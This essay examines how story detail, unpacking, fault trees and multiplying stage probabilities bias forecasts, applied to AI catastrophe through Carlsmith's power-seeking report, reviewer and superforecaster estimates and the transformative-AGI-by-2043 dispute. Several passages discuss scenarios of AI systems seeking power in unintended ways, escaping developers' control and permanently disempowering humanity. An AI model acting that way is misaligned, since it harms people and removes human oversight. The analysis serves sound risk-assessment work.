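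Adding details to a story makes the story less probable without making its outcome less probable. Suppose catastrophe could happen in 1,000 mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 0.01%. A sceptic could rightly dismiss every one of these stories as far-fetched, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 10%. Likewise, an optimist's particular account of how humanity survives can be improbable without making survival improbable. Before counting a detail against an outcome, a critic should ask whether the outcome could happen without it. If the virus in the opening story could just as well have been a fleet of drones, showing that the virus would not work rules out only one way for catastrophe to happen.

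### Listing the ways it could happen

Someone who accepts this advice might give up on a single story and list many ways in which the outcome could come about. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain why this also changes people's estimates. According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

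s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for B.

Suppose a manager is judging whether a project will be late. If "late" has a support of 2 and "on time" has a support of 3, the manager gives a 40% chance of delay. Someone then replaces "late" with "late because of illness, a supplier's failure, a change in the design or anything else". This describes the same event, but the manager remembers more reasons for it. If support for "late" rises to 3, the judged chance of delay rises to 50%. If someone instead lists ways the project could finish on time, and support for "on time" rises to 5, the judged chance of delay falls to about 29%.

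Tversky and Koehler call this kind of listing "unpacking". They report experiments confirming that people judge a hypothesis more probable when it is unpacked and less probable when the alternative is unpacked. They also found that when people judge several parts of an event separately, their answers tend to add up to more than their answer for the whole. The excess was larger when people estimated probabilities than when they estimated frequencies.

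The theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities should add up to 100%. But *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, a later paper by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which the totals were sometimes above 100% and sometimes below it. Unpacking therefore doesn't raise every estimate by a fixed amount that a careful reader could subtract.

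If the theory applies to AI, the wording of a survey question could change the results. People would give catastrophe a higher probability if the question listed engineered pandemics, automated warfare and a gradual loss of control, and a lower one if it listed ways people might survive. The essayist who put doom at 90% preferred to argue from a list of unsolved problems. Such a list may correct readers' estimates by reminding them of dangers they had forgotten, but it would probably make them more worried even if they had forgotten nothing important.

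### The car that won't start

Leaving things off a list has the opposite effect. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a diagram of reasons a car might not start. They asked people to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to divide the delays among the causes in the diagram. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures.

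One group of 93 people saw a diagram with six named causes of delay (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine trouble and mischief) and a heading for "all other problems". They attributed 7.8% of the delays to "all other problems". A second group of 29 saw the diagram without the starting system, the ignition system or mischief. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", which should therefore have received 46.8% by the first group's estimates. The second group gave it 14%, and attributed most of the difference to the battery and the fuel system.

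A third group, of 26 people, saw a diagram that omitted the battery, the fuel system and other engine trouble. By the first group's estimates, "all other problems" should have received 61.1%, but it received 22.7%. Car mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, did little better. Those who saw a shortened diagram gave "all other problems" 21.5%, while the estimates of mechanics who saw the full diagram implied 44.1%. In a second study, people who saw shortened diagrams also thought that cars were less likely to fail to start.

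These comparisons show that the groups were inconsistent, but not which group was right. Nobody counted the real causes of delay, and the full diagram may have led people to give too much weight to mischief. The 1978 study also found that adding detail to the diagram had only small effects, although splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important. Naming a cause people would otherwise forget may matter more than describing one they already have in mind.

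Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, considered three explanations for why people assign too little probability to "all other problems" in a fault tree. They may fail to think of the causes left out of the diagram, they may be unsure which heading a cause belongs under, or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. Such trust is often reasonable, but it would be dangerous when reading a safety plan whose writers had overlooked something.

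Slovic and colleagues describe similar effects outside the laboratory. They cite research from 1962 which found that people living on flood plains had trouble imagining floods larger than those they had experienced. Leading researchers in genetic engineering, however, soon regretted telling the public about remote risks from newly created organisms, because the discussion made hypothetical dangers seem real. Either comparison could apply to warnings about AI. Critics may be unable to imagine a disaster that has never happened, or the warnings may have made an improbable disaster easy to imagine.

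### All of these, or any of these

People also make mistakes when they know the probabilities of the parts and only have to combine them. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of the series to be too close to that of each event in it, so that they overestimated the chance that all the events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

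*Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes three bets on drawing marbles from a bag. The first is to draw a red marble from a bag in which half are red, which has a 50% chance. The second is to draw seven reds in a row from a bag in which 90% are red, putting the marble back each time, which has about a 48% chance (0.9⁷). The third is to draw at least one red in seven tries from a bag in which 10% are red, which has about a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷). Most people chose the worse bet both times, preferring the 48% bet to the 50% bet and the 50% bet to the 52% bet.

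Tversky and Kahneman think people start from the 90% or the 10% and adjust too little. They expect the same mistake in practical life. A plan usually needs every step to work, so people are too confident that it will succeed. A complex machine fails if any essential part fails, so people underestimate the chance of a breakdown. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave people more experience with the separate events. People's estimates then followed the true probabilities more closely, but were still too high.

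People underestimate the probability that at least one of a list of alternatives will happen, even though listing the alternatives raises their estimates, as support theory predicts. Someone who reads ten ways AI could cause catastrophe may give catastrophe a higher probability than someone who reads none, but still a lower one than their own estimates for the ten ways imply. If they judge each way separately and add up the estimates, the total may be too high, because each estimate was too high or because some of the ways overlap.

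Adding a weak item to a list can even make the list less persuasive. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, which it cannot be. Their answers looked as if they had averaged the two likelihoods. Adding a far-fetched danger to a plausible one may therefore make listeners less worried, although the extra danger can only raise the total risk.

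### The bind for both sides

Anyone who answers a demand for a concrete path therefore has to choose between three bad options. They can tell one specific story, which is improbable but which some listeners will believe too readily. They can say only that the outcome is likely, which won't persuade listeners who can't picture it. Or they can list many possible paths, but then a critic can fairly suspect that people are persuaded partly by the length of the list. Optimists explaining how people will keep AI under control face this choice too, as do pessimists explaining how they will fail.

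If the laboratory findings carry over to AI, each way of presenting a path should affect estimates roughly as follows.

| Presentation | Used for catastrophe | Used for safety | Who took part in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detailed story | The story seems too likely, so risk looks too high | The story seems too likely, so safety looks too high | Students, doctors and professional forecasters |
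| A long list of separate ways | Risk looks higher than without the list | Safety looks higher than without the list | Mainly students |
| A short list plus "anything else" | Risk looks lower than with a full list | Safety looks lower than with a full list | Students and car mechanics |
| A chain of likely steps, all of them needed | Risk looks too high | Safety looks too high | People choosing between gambles |
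| Several unlikely ways, combined into one estimate | Risk looks too low | Safety looks too low | People choosing between gambles |

None of these experiments was about AI. The Istanbul study comes closest because professionals were forecasting real events, but they answered a questionnaire rather than defending an estimate against critics. *Naive probability* (2015) reports that people also gave inconsistent estimates for combinations of real possibilities, so the problem isn't limited to questions about bank tellers and marbles. People who have argued about AI for years have probably met most of the dangers on a typical list, so unpacking might affect them less. They may also have repeated one story so often that it seems more likely to them than it is.

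The known remedies for this error may not work for forecasts of AI catastrophe. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group a higher figure, even though it is part of the first. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, and 11% when they also first estimated how many of the men were over 55. A forecaster could imagine 100 possible futures, and estimate how many contain a hostile superintelligence before estimating how many contain one that kills everyone. But unlike the men in a survey, who could be counted, these futures are invented, and the forecaster may fill them with whichever story is easiest to imagine.

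## Is it a fallacy to multiply the probabilities of many stages?

One way to resist a persuasive story is to list the stages it requires, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. When people do this for AI catastrophe, or for very advanced AI, the answer is often tiny, and critics often dismiss it as the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky gave the mistake that name in 2016, after previously calling it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". His main example was a forecast about Donald Trump.

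In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver argued that Trump had to get through six "stages of doom" and had at best a 50% chance at each, and six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference site, lists the stages as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire (the first states to vote), winnowing, delegate accumulation, and the endgame, when party leaders might try to stop Trump.

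By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 50% × 50% = 25% chance of passing the last two, but Yudkowsky pointed out that prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance at 74%. Trump won the nomination.

Yudkowsky accepted that a low estimate might have been reasonable in 2015. He objected that Silver's numbers implied Trump would probably lose even if he won the early states and outlasted most of his rivals.

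Silver did not stick to those numbers. According to Morris (2016), he had raised his estimate to 12 or 13% by early January, before anyone had voted. The original numbers would have given only 6%, even if we count the first two stages as passed by then.

The market price was not a perfect benchmark either. Political Wire's *Trump has to win on first ballot* (2016) quotes Silver as saying that Trump's chances on the betting exchange Betfair had dropped from about 70% to 56%, which was still more than twice 25%. Silver thought the prices made little sense, because bettors also saw a 63% chance that the party convention would need more than one ballot. Even if Trump won every convention decided on the first ballot, that would account for only 37 of the 56 percentage points. To make up the other 19, he would have to win about 30% of the conventions with several ballots. Silver was again splitting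 a forecast into parts, and this time it was useful because it exposed an assumption that bettors may not have noticed they were making.

Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* notes that improbable events happen all the time, so Trump's victory does not prove that Nate Silver's 2% estimate was wrong. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, discusses Silver's later suggestion that he should have started at 10 to 12%. The victory was five or six times as likely under that estimate as under 2%, which is decent evidence against Silver's original number but little evidence about whether other people's multi-stage estimates are too low.

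### Three faults

The rule for two events extends to any number of them. For four,

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) × P(D|A and B and C).

Yudkowsky thinks people who use this rule usually make some combination of three mistakes. They use unconditional probabilities where the rule requires conditional ones, they overlook other routes to the outcome, and they choose numbers too close to the middle.

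To see how much harm unconditional probabilities can do, imagine a candidate who may or may not have an unusual appeal to voters. There is a 50% chance that the candidate has it, in which case they pass each of six stages 90% of the time. Without it, they pass each stage 10% of the time. Anyone who considers a single stage in isolation should give the candidate a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the true chance of passing all six is

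0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%,

which is 17 times higher.

The estimate of 50% is correct only for the first stage. Each pass is evidence that the candidate has the appeal, so the chance of passing rises to 82% at the second stage, 89% at the third, and about 90% at each later stage. After four passes the candidate almost certainly has the appeal, and the chance of passing the last two stages is 81%, much closer to the market's 74% for Trump than to Silver's 25%. The appeal is a common cause, a factor that makes several stages succeed or fail together. In a chain of stages leading to AI catastrophe, a common cause might be fierce competition between companies, which would make developers more likely both to skip safety tests and to ignore later warnings.

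Success at one stage can also make the next one harder. A candidate who wins early may frighten the party's leaders into uniting behind a rival. If each of two stages has a 50% chance by itself, but passing the first cuts the chance of passing the second to 30%, the candidate has a 15% chance of passing both. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives 25%, which is too high.

Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they need conditional probabilities don't adjust them enough. Someone who imagines Trump winning four stages learns less than someone who watches it happen, because imagining a surprise doesn't force a person to work out what they had misunderstood.

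The second mistake is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Arbital gives Silver's endgame as an example, since Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. Yudkowsky wrote in his original post that he did not think this mistake played a critical role in Silver's forecast, and that seems right. If passing the endgame means only not being stopped at the convention, Trump still had to pass it, but he was almost certain to do so once he had enough delegates.

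Probability estimates that are too close to 50% can distort the result as much as missing a common cause. Suppose ten stages each have a 95% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones happened. The chance that all ten happen is 60%. A forecaster too cautious to go above 80% for any stage would put it at 11% at most. Underconfidence about each stage makes the forecaster overconfident that the outcome won't happen.

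Yudkowsky thinks this is a particular danger for people who have read a lot about overconfidence. The market's 74% for Trump implied something like a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning the convention. A forecaster who gave those numbers without citing a market would have sounded rash. He also warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

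But choosing middling numbers can also make the answer too high. The same forecaster might give 10% to an eleventh stage whose true chance is 1%. The true answer for the whole chain would then be 0.6%, and the forecaster's would be 1.1%. The direction of the error depends on whether the stages are all likely or the chain contains a very unlikely one.

### Kaufman's reply

In his post, Yudkowsky also called an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that a company would freeze him after his death and people in the future would revive him. He listed everything that could go wrong and multiplied together the chances of avoiding each problem.

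Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. For instance, he had estimated the chance that his cryonics company would go out of business given that society had not collapsed. He had left out other routes to revival because he saw only one serious one, scanning his brain and running it as a computer simulation. He put the chance of reviving his body under 0.1%, because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. He also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before doing the calculation how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up, so he was not a motivated sceptic.

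He conceded that the many "other" categories in his first version added up to a 75% chance of cryonics failing for unlisted reasons. He had fixed this in a later version. He also agreed that it is really hard to imagine a series of events fully enough to absorb what they would have taught you, and said this was a reason to take such estimates less seriously.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how this could have affected Kaufman's answer. As the commenter read it, Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that a company would freeze him properly and keep him frozen. If that did happen, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman had made some adjustments like this. He thought that if people could ever simulate him, it probably wouldn't be too expensive, because computers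 would be very cheap by then. But nobody can think of every such explanation and adjust some thirty probabilities for each.

Kaufman's argument about the name seems stronger. The product rule is a theorem, so if every number in the chain is correct, so is the probability that all the stages happen. A critic of the final number has to show that some stage has the wrong conditional probability, or that the outcome can happen without that stage. As another commenter complained, the label makes it unclear whether the fallacy is using stages at all or making the mistakes Yudkowsky lists, and people can use the label to reject an estimate without finding an error in it. Yudkowsky advised never multiplying the probabilities of stages this way, but his list of mistakes doesn't support advice that strong.

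### Does breaking a forecast into stages help?

Kaufman asked for more cases in which the method had succeeded or failed. Years later, in an EA Forum comment on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, he said it had been "very premature" to name the mistake as a fallacy, because Yudkowsky had only two examples. One was Kaufman's own cryonics estimate, which nobody can check yet.

Kaufman's main evidence for the method is its use in business. A company that wants to predict its sales might find that 20% of visitors to its website put something in the basket, 50% of those start to pay, and 80% of those finish. Multiplying these gives an estimate that 8% of visitors will buy something. He says such estimates aren't perfect but are much better than guessing the final figure directly.

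The method works in this example because the company has unusually good data, which forecasters of AI catastrophe lack. The company counts how many people who reached one stage went on to the next, so its probabilities are automatically conditional. It also has thousands of visitors to count, so it has little need for cautious guesses near 50%.

The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, is a closer comparison because its questions were about events that happen once. In a comment, a former participant recalled top forecasters there breaking questions into stages "all the time" and did not remember anyone thinking the method inaccurate. This is encouraging, but it is one person's memory, and these forecasters may have been good enough to notice when a multiplied probability looked wrong and correct it.

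In Bar-Hillel's gambles, people overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen. Multiplying corrects this error when people know the probability of each event, but when they have to guess, it may make the estimate too low instead. A fair test would have the same forecasters answer many questions both directly and by stages, then compare the accuracy of the two methods once the outcomes were known.

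Multiplying a forecaster's chances of not underestimating each stage doesn't prove that long chains mislead. Suppose a good forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage, 80% for the second because conditional probabilities are harder to estimate, and then 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the rest. These multiply to 8%, which implies a 92% chance of underestimating at least one stage. But the chances aren't independent, because they all depend on the forecaster's skill, and a forecaster who handles the third stage well will probably handle the fourth well too. Underestimating one stage also doesn't make the final answer too low if the forecaster has overestimated another.

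### Missed routes or missed connections?

Failing to condition properly is probably a more common problem in estimates of AI catastrophe than missing routes, which is what people who invoke the fallacy often complain about. Some stages are hard to avoid. For example, AI can hardly take over unless somebody builds a system capable of it. This is one reason the six premises in Carlsmith's report may cover most of the ways a takeover could happen.

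It is much harder to stop a general outlook from influencing every stage. Someone who believes that institutions usually muddle through will doubt both that companies would release a dangerous system and that governments would fail to contain one. When asked to assume that companies have released the system and then judge whether governments would contain it, this person should become less confident in institutions, because some have already failed in that scenario. Most people will revise only their view of the companies.

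Disagreement between forecasters makes the problem worse. People often build these chains because somebody else's estimate is much higher than theirs. If the early stages come true, that supports the other person's whole way of thinking, including the parts that seem unconvincing. A sceptic who imagines that the first three stages have happened as the pessimist predicted should therefore move towards the pessimist's probability for the fourth, even without seeing what is wrong with their own reasons for a lower one. The same applies to a pessimist who builds a chain of everything that must go right for humanity to survive.

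### The reverse error

Similar mistakes can make an estimate too high when someone combines alternatives. Suppose there are twenty independent ways for AI to cause catastrophe, each with a 1% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is 18%. If a forecaster is reluctant to go as low as 1% and says 5% for each, that chance becomes 64%. Adding the twenty 5% estimates would give 100%.

A common cause can also limit the total risk. If all twenty ways require an AI to escape its developers' control, and the chance of that is only 10%, the total risk cannot exceed 10%, however long the list is.

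This error is harder to catch because people rarely write the sum down. They say that the case for doom is disjunctive, list several problems, and leave the reader thinking the total must be high. Silver's forecast, by contrast, had numbers that Yudkowsky could check against events. Optimists can make the same mistake by listing many ways superhuman AI might be safe without asking how likely each one is or whether they all depend on the same assumption.

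### Transformative AI by 2043

The best-known recent dispute about the fallacy is over whether very advanced AI will arrive at all. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry for Open Philanthropy's contest, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied ten probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the previous conditions hold. By "transformative AGI" they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they interpret as under $25 an hour.

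| Condition | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| People find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human work | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
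| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the fallacy and admitted that almost any product of ten probabilities will be low. They argued that they had avoided the usual mistakes because their conditions were general enough to cover many kinds of AI and their probabilities were conditional. For example, they gave 46% for chips and electricity, but would have given much less without assuming that the earlier conditions held.

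According to an appendix, 0.4% may be a less confident estimate than it sounds, but the neutral starting point depends on how one lists the outcomes. If the only two outcomes are "transformative AGI" and "no transformative AGI", an even split gives 50%. If every combination of ten yes-or-no conditions is equally likely, the chance that all ten hold is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%, and 0.4% is about four times that.

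The most damaging objection in the EA Forum discussion was that many of the conditions are not separate requirements. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and cheaper chips can compensate for worse algorithms. A commenter compared the method to taking five quantities, each equally likely to be above or below its average, and estimating the chance that their sum is above average as 1 in 32. That is the chance that all five are above average, but the sum is above average half the time, because a high value for one quantity can make up for a low value for another.

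One of the two replied that they had used conditional probabilities, but as the commenter pointed out, this doesn't answer the objection. Even a perfect estimate of the chance that all five quantities are above average is an estimate of the wrong thing. So missed routes seem to matter a lot for this chain, though they may matter little for some others.

Another commenter did find a probability that was not properly conditional. The 30% chance that war would derail progress depended heavily on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. But the fifth condition assumes that chip production has already grown massively, so Taiwan would probably be less important by then. One of the two called this "a great criticism" and said they might have based the number too much on where factories are today.

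The same commenter noticed that the list contains five things that could derail progress and nothing that could speed it up. An international race, an investment boom, or an expensive early AGI that made scientific breakthroughs might speed it up. Giving each of these a 5% chance of putting the world back on track raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 14%, and even a 1% chance for each raises it to about 3%. The original side replied that including such events is "very reasonable" and leads to much higher numbers.

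The 14% figure is an illustration rather than a corrected answer, because the commenter chose 5% only as an example. Almost all of the increase comes from three alternatives that nobody had examined in detail, so the new calculation is as open to the reverse error as the old one is to the multiple-stage fallacy. The commenter also acknowledged a reason to lower these numbers. If the world is not on track by 2043, it may be decades behind, and then a boom or a race would not be enough.

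### How the estimate looks in late 2026

Nobody can settle the question before 2043, but we can test the estimate the way Yudkowsky tested Silver's. If the first three conditions came true, algorithms could learn nearly any human job, learn faster than people do, and run for less than $25 an hour. The probabilities of the remaining seven conditions multiply to about 10%. Anyone who thinks such a world would have a better than 10% chance of reaching transformative AGI by 2043 should think that some of those seven probabilities are too low. The 10% is more defensible if the first three conditions come true only in the early 2040s, because little time would be left to build robots and factories.

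The first condition looks more likely than it did in 2023. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review recorded in July for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin (2026) counts a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and signs that AI might be starting to build itself among the year's main evidence. The evidence changed when Wiblin was about to publish an explanation of why people were expecting AGI to take longer. A 60% probability for the algorithms therefore looks somewhat low.

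But AI still struggled to run a business. Researchers were testing it with simulated vending machines and a real café and shop, where AI managers had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin lists the gap between AI's performance on tidy tasks and messy ones among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

That pattern partly supports the reasoning behind the 40% for fast learning. In the 2023 discussion, one of the two argued that AI learns quickly when a computer can simulate the task and score the result, as in the board game Go, but slowly when it has to wait for feedback from the world, in tasks such as running a company or teaching children to swim. Whether 40% was too low depends on how much of the messy work AI can learn from simulations or from very few real attempts.

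On the cost condition, a commenter pointed out in 2023 that the language model GPT-4 could write text for much less than a person paid $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were asking about a system that can do nearly every job, so cheap writing doesn't meet their condition. But their 16% depended on an estimate that matching a human brain takes 10²⁰ to 10²¹ computer operations per second. Another commenter tried their online calculator and found that the final answer was surprisingly sensitive to how much less computation an AGI might need. If the condition had an 80% chance instead of 16%, the final estimate would be 2%.

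The discussion also contains a prediction that people can check before 2043. One of the two wrote that if, by 2030, self-driving cars could quickly learn to drive in new places with unfamiliar signs and rules, that would be strong evidence for earlier AGI.

Even if the estimate is right, it should not reassure anyone much about AI catastrophe. In the EA Forum discussion, one of its two authors wrote that they would have given higher probabilities under a looser definition, such as AI as smart as humans, and that they considered AI safety an important and neglected problem. AI could cause a catastrophe before it is cheap enough to replace nearly every worker, and it could be dangerous without being able to do physical jobs such as teaching swimming.

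### A checklist for estimates with many stages

These checks apply equally to a chain leading to catastrophe and to one leading to safety.

1. Write down a direct estimate of the outcome before multiplying anything. If the product is very different, find out which stage is responsible before deciding which number to trust.
2. Define each stage so that two people would agree on whether it had happened. Much of the argument about transformative AGI was about what the 60% for "algorithms" referred to.
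3. For each stage, try to describe a way for the outcome to happen without it. If that is easy, the stage isn't necessary, and the estimate must include the other route.
4. Check whether doing very well on one stage could make up for failing another. If it could, model the total (such as computing power multiplied by efficiency) and don't require a pass on each.
5. Before estimating a late stage, write a few sentences explaining why the earlier ones happened. Then ask what else would be true in that world.
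6. Cover the first half of the list, suppose that all of it has come true, and estimate the outcome again. Compare this with the product of the remaining stages.
7. Combine neighbouring stages and see whether the numbers still seem right. Anyone who gives two stages 80% each is committed to 64% for the pair.
8. Reconsider every number that is there because a more extreme one would sound arrogant. In a chain this usually means asking whether 80% should be 97%, and in a list of alternatives whether 5% should be 0.1%.
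9. If the list includes events that could block the outcome, look equally hard for events that could bring it about, and estimate those just as carefully.

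## What happened when forecasters estimated AI catastrophe stage by stage?

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe in stages. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out six premises about the world up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

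| Premise | In plain words | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | People can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could gain from power | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build them without unintended power-seeking than to build ones that have this flaw but still look worth deploying | 40% | 21% |
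| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

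In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith wrote that his estimate had risen from about 5% to more than 10%. Both figures leave out some other dangers, such as AI that gives too much power to the wrong people.

Carlsmith put the probability that alignment would be difficult at only 40%, although he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. A system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone deployed it. He also expected people to get some warning from small failures before one that did $1 trillion of damage. That is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so he thought people might still regain control afterward.

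He did not trust the final number much. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

### Guarding against the fallacy

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and listed much the same mistakes as Yudkowsky. He accepted that catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises was false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore called his estimate a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two. But he pointed out that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that a bias in one method does not make another method better.

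To check whether the number of premises mattered, he wrote a shorter version of the argument in an appendix. It assigns a 65% chance that people can build the systems, a 35% chance that aligning them is much harder, and a 20% chance that they then disempower humanity catastrophically. These also multiply to about 5%. Another version lists ways to be safe, with a 35% chance that nobody can build the systems, a 65% chance that alignment is not much harder if they can, and an 80% chance that no catastrophe follows even if alignment is much harder. Any one of these is enough, so the total chance of safety is about 95%.

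This is a weak test, because Carlsmith deliberately made the versions agree. He doubted that the versions removed much bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. Giving the versions to different people and comparing their answers would have been more informative.

A commenter on the reviews of the report made a useful argument against being too cautious about high probabilities. Giving a premise 100% has the same effect on the estimate as leaving it off the list, so it shouldn't seem any bolder. If forecasters refused to give 100% to any premise, adding ten as safe as "the laws of physics have not destroyed the universe" at 99% each would cut the estimate by about a tenth.

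Another reader objected that a 5% chance of catastrophe means being 95% sure there won't be one, which seemed far too confident. The reader admitted that such confidence can be reasonable, since we should be fairly sure that the next ball drawn from an urn with balls of seventeen colours won't be magenta. But to this reader catastrophe looked like the natural result of carrying on as we are, so the objection depends on the disputed question of which outcome is the default.

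### The reviewers' numbers

Twelve people, including philosophers and AI safety researchers, reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. The median was just under 3%, and the estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to over 77%, from Nate Soares, who used three broader stages.

The individual stages show where such a gap comes from. Thorstad gave 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. Replacing those two numbers with Carlsmith's and keeping Thorstad's other four raises the overall estimate to 0.7%. So nearly all of their disagreement is about whether aligning AI is much harder than building it and whether a trillion-dollar failure would lead to permanent loss of control.

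Forecasters could also reach the same final number while disagreeing about the stages. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer both ended up at 2%, but Wallace gave 10% to timelines and 95% to high-impact failures, while the anonymous reviewer gave them 90% and 10%. Wallace thought people probably wouldn't build the systems by 2070, whereas the other reviewer thought they would but could probably prevent serious damage.

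Two reviewers got a lower probability of catastrophe when they multiplied their estimates for each stage than when they judged it overall. The researcher Ben Garfinkel's estimates multiply to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He thought the number of premises might have biased his answer downwards, even if catastrophe does require all of them. Daniel Kokotajlo's six estimates multiply to 44%, but he put the overall probability at 65%, partly because he was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy.

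When the two estimates differ like this, either could be wrong. Garfinkel may have failed to imagine what he would have learned if the earlier stages had happened, which would make 0.4% too low. Or his guess of a couple of percent may have been too high, since people tend to overestimate the chance that a whole series of events will happen. A forecaster who discussed the report online thought that people who predict world events often make the second mistake, and that splitting a question into steps helps correct it.

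The gap may also be too small to need explaining. Garfinkel gave 30%, 80%, 15%, 50%, 30% and 75%. If he had given 40%, 90%, 25%, 65%, 40% and 80%, he would have reached 1.9%. None of those changes is larger than 15 points, and probably no one can estimate these premises more precisely than that.

One writer checked whether a general outlook had influenced the reviewers' estimates at every stage, and found that reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise mostly gave high probabilities to others too. The writer warned that such a small sample deserves almost no trust. The pattern also doesn't show whether the optimists or the pessimists had the better outlook.

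### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment to have the report reviewed by "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Twenty-one of them, including ten with expertise in AI, worked through the premises individually in 2022. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and the group gave its final forecasts in May 2023. The superforecasters' numbers for the premises and the overall estimate are medians.

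| | 2021 report | Superforecasters working alone | Superforecasters in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

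The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises of the argument. By May 2023, their medians implied a 42% chance that the premises about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty would all hold, twice his 21%. But they gave the remaining three premises a combined chance of only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They expected dangerous systems to be possible and tempting to build, but thought people would very probably stop these systems before they took over.

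Part of the difference is about ethics. Whether a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe depends on what makes a future good, and Carlsmith was especially reluctant to defer to forecasters about that. Without that premise, his estimate is 5.4% and theirs is 0.5%.

The product of the median stage estimates can be higher or lower than the median overall estimate even if every forecaster multiplies correctly, because the product of the medians is not usually the median of the products. The gap in the last column, where the product is 0.2% and the overall estimate is 1%, therefore does not by itself show the multiple-stage fallacy. When the superforecasters worked alone, the product was instead three times the overall estimate.

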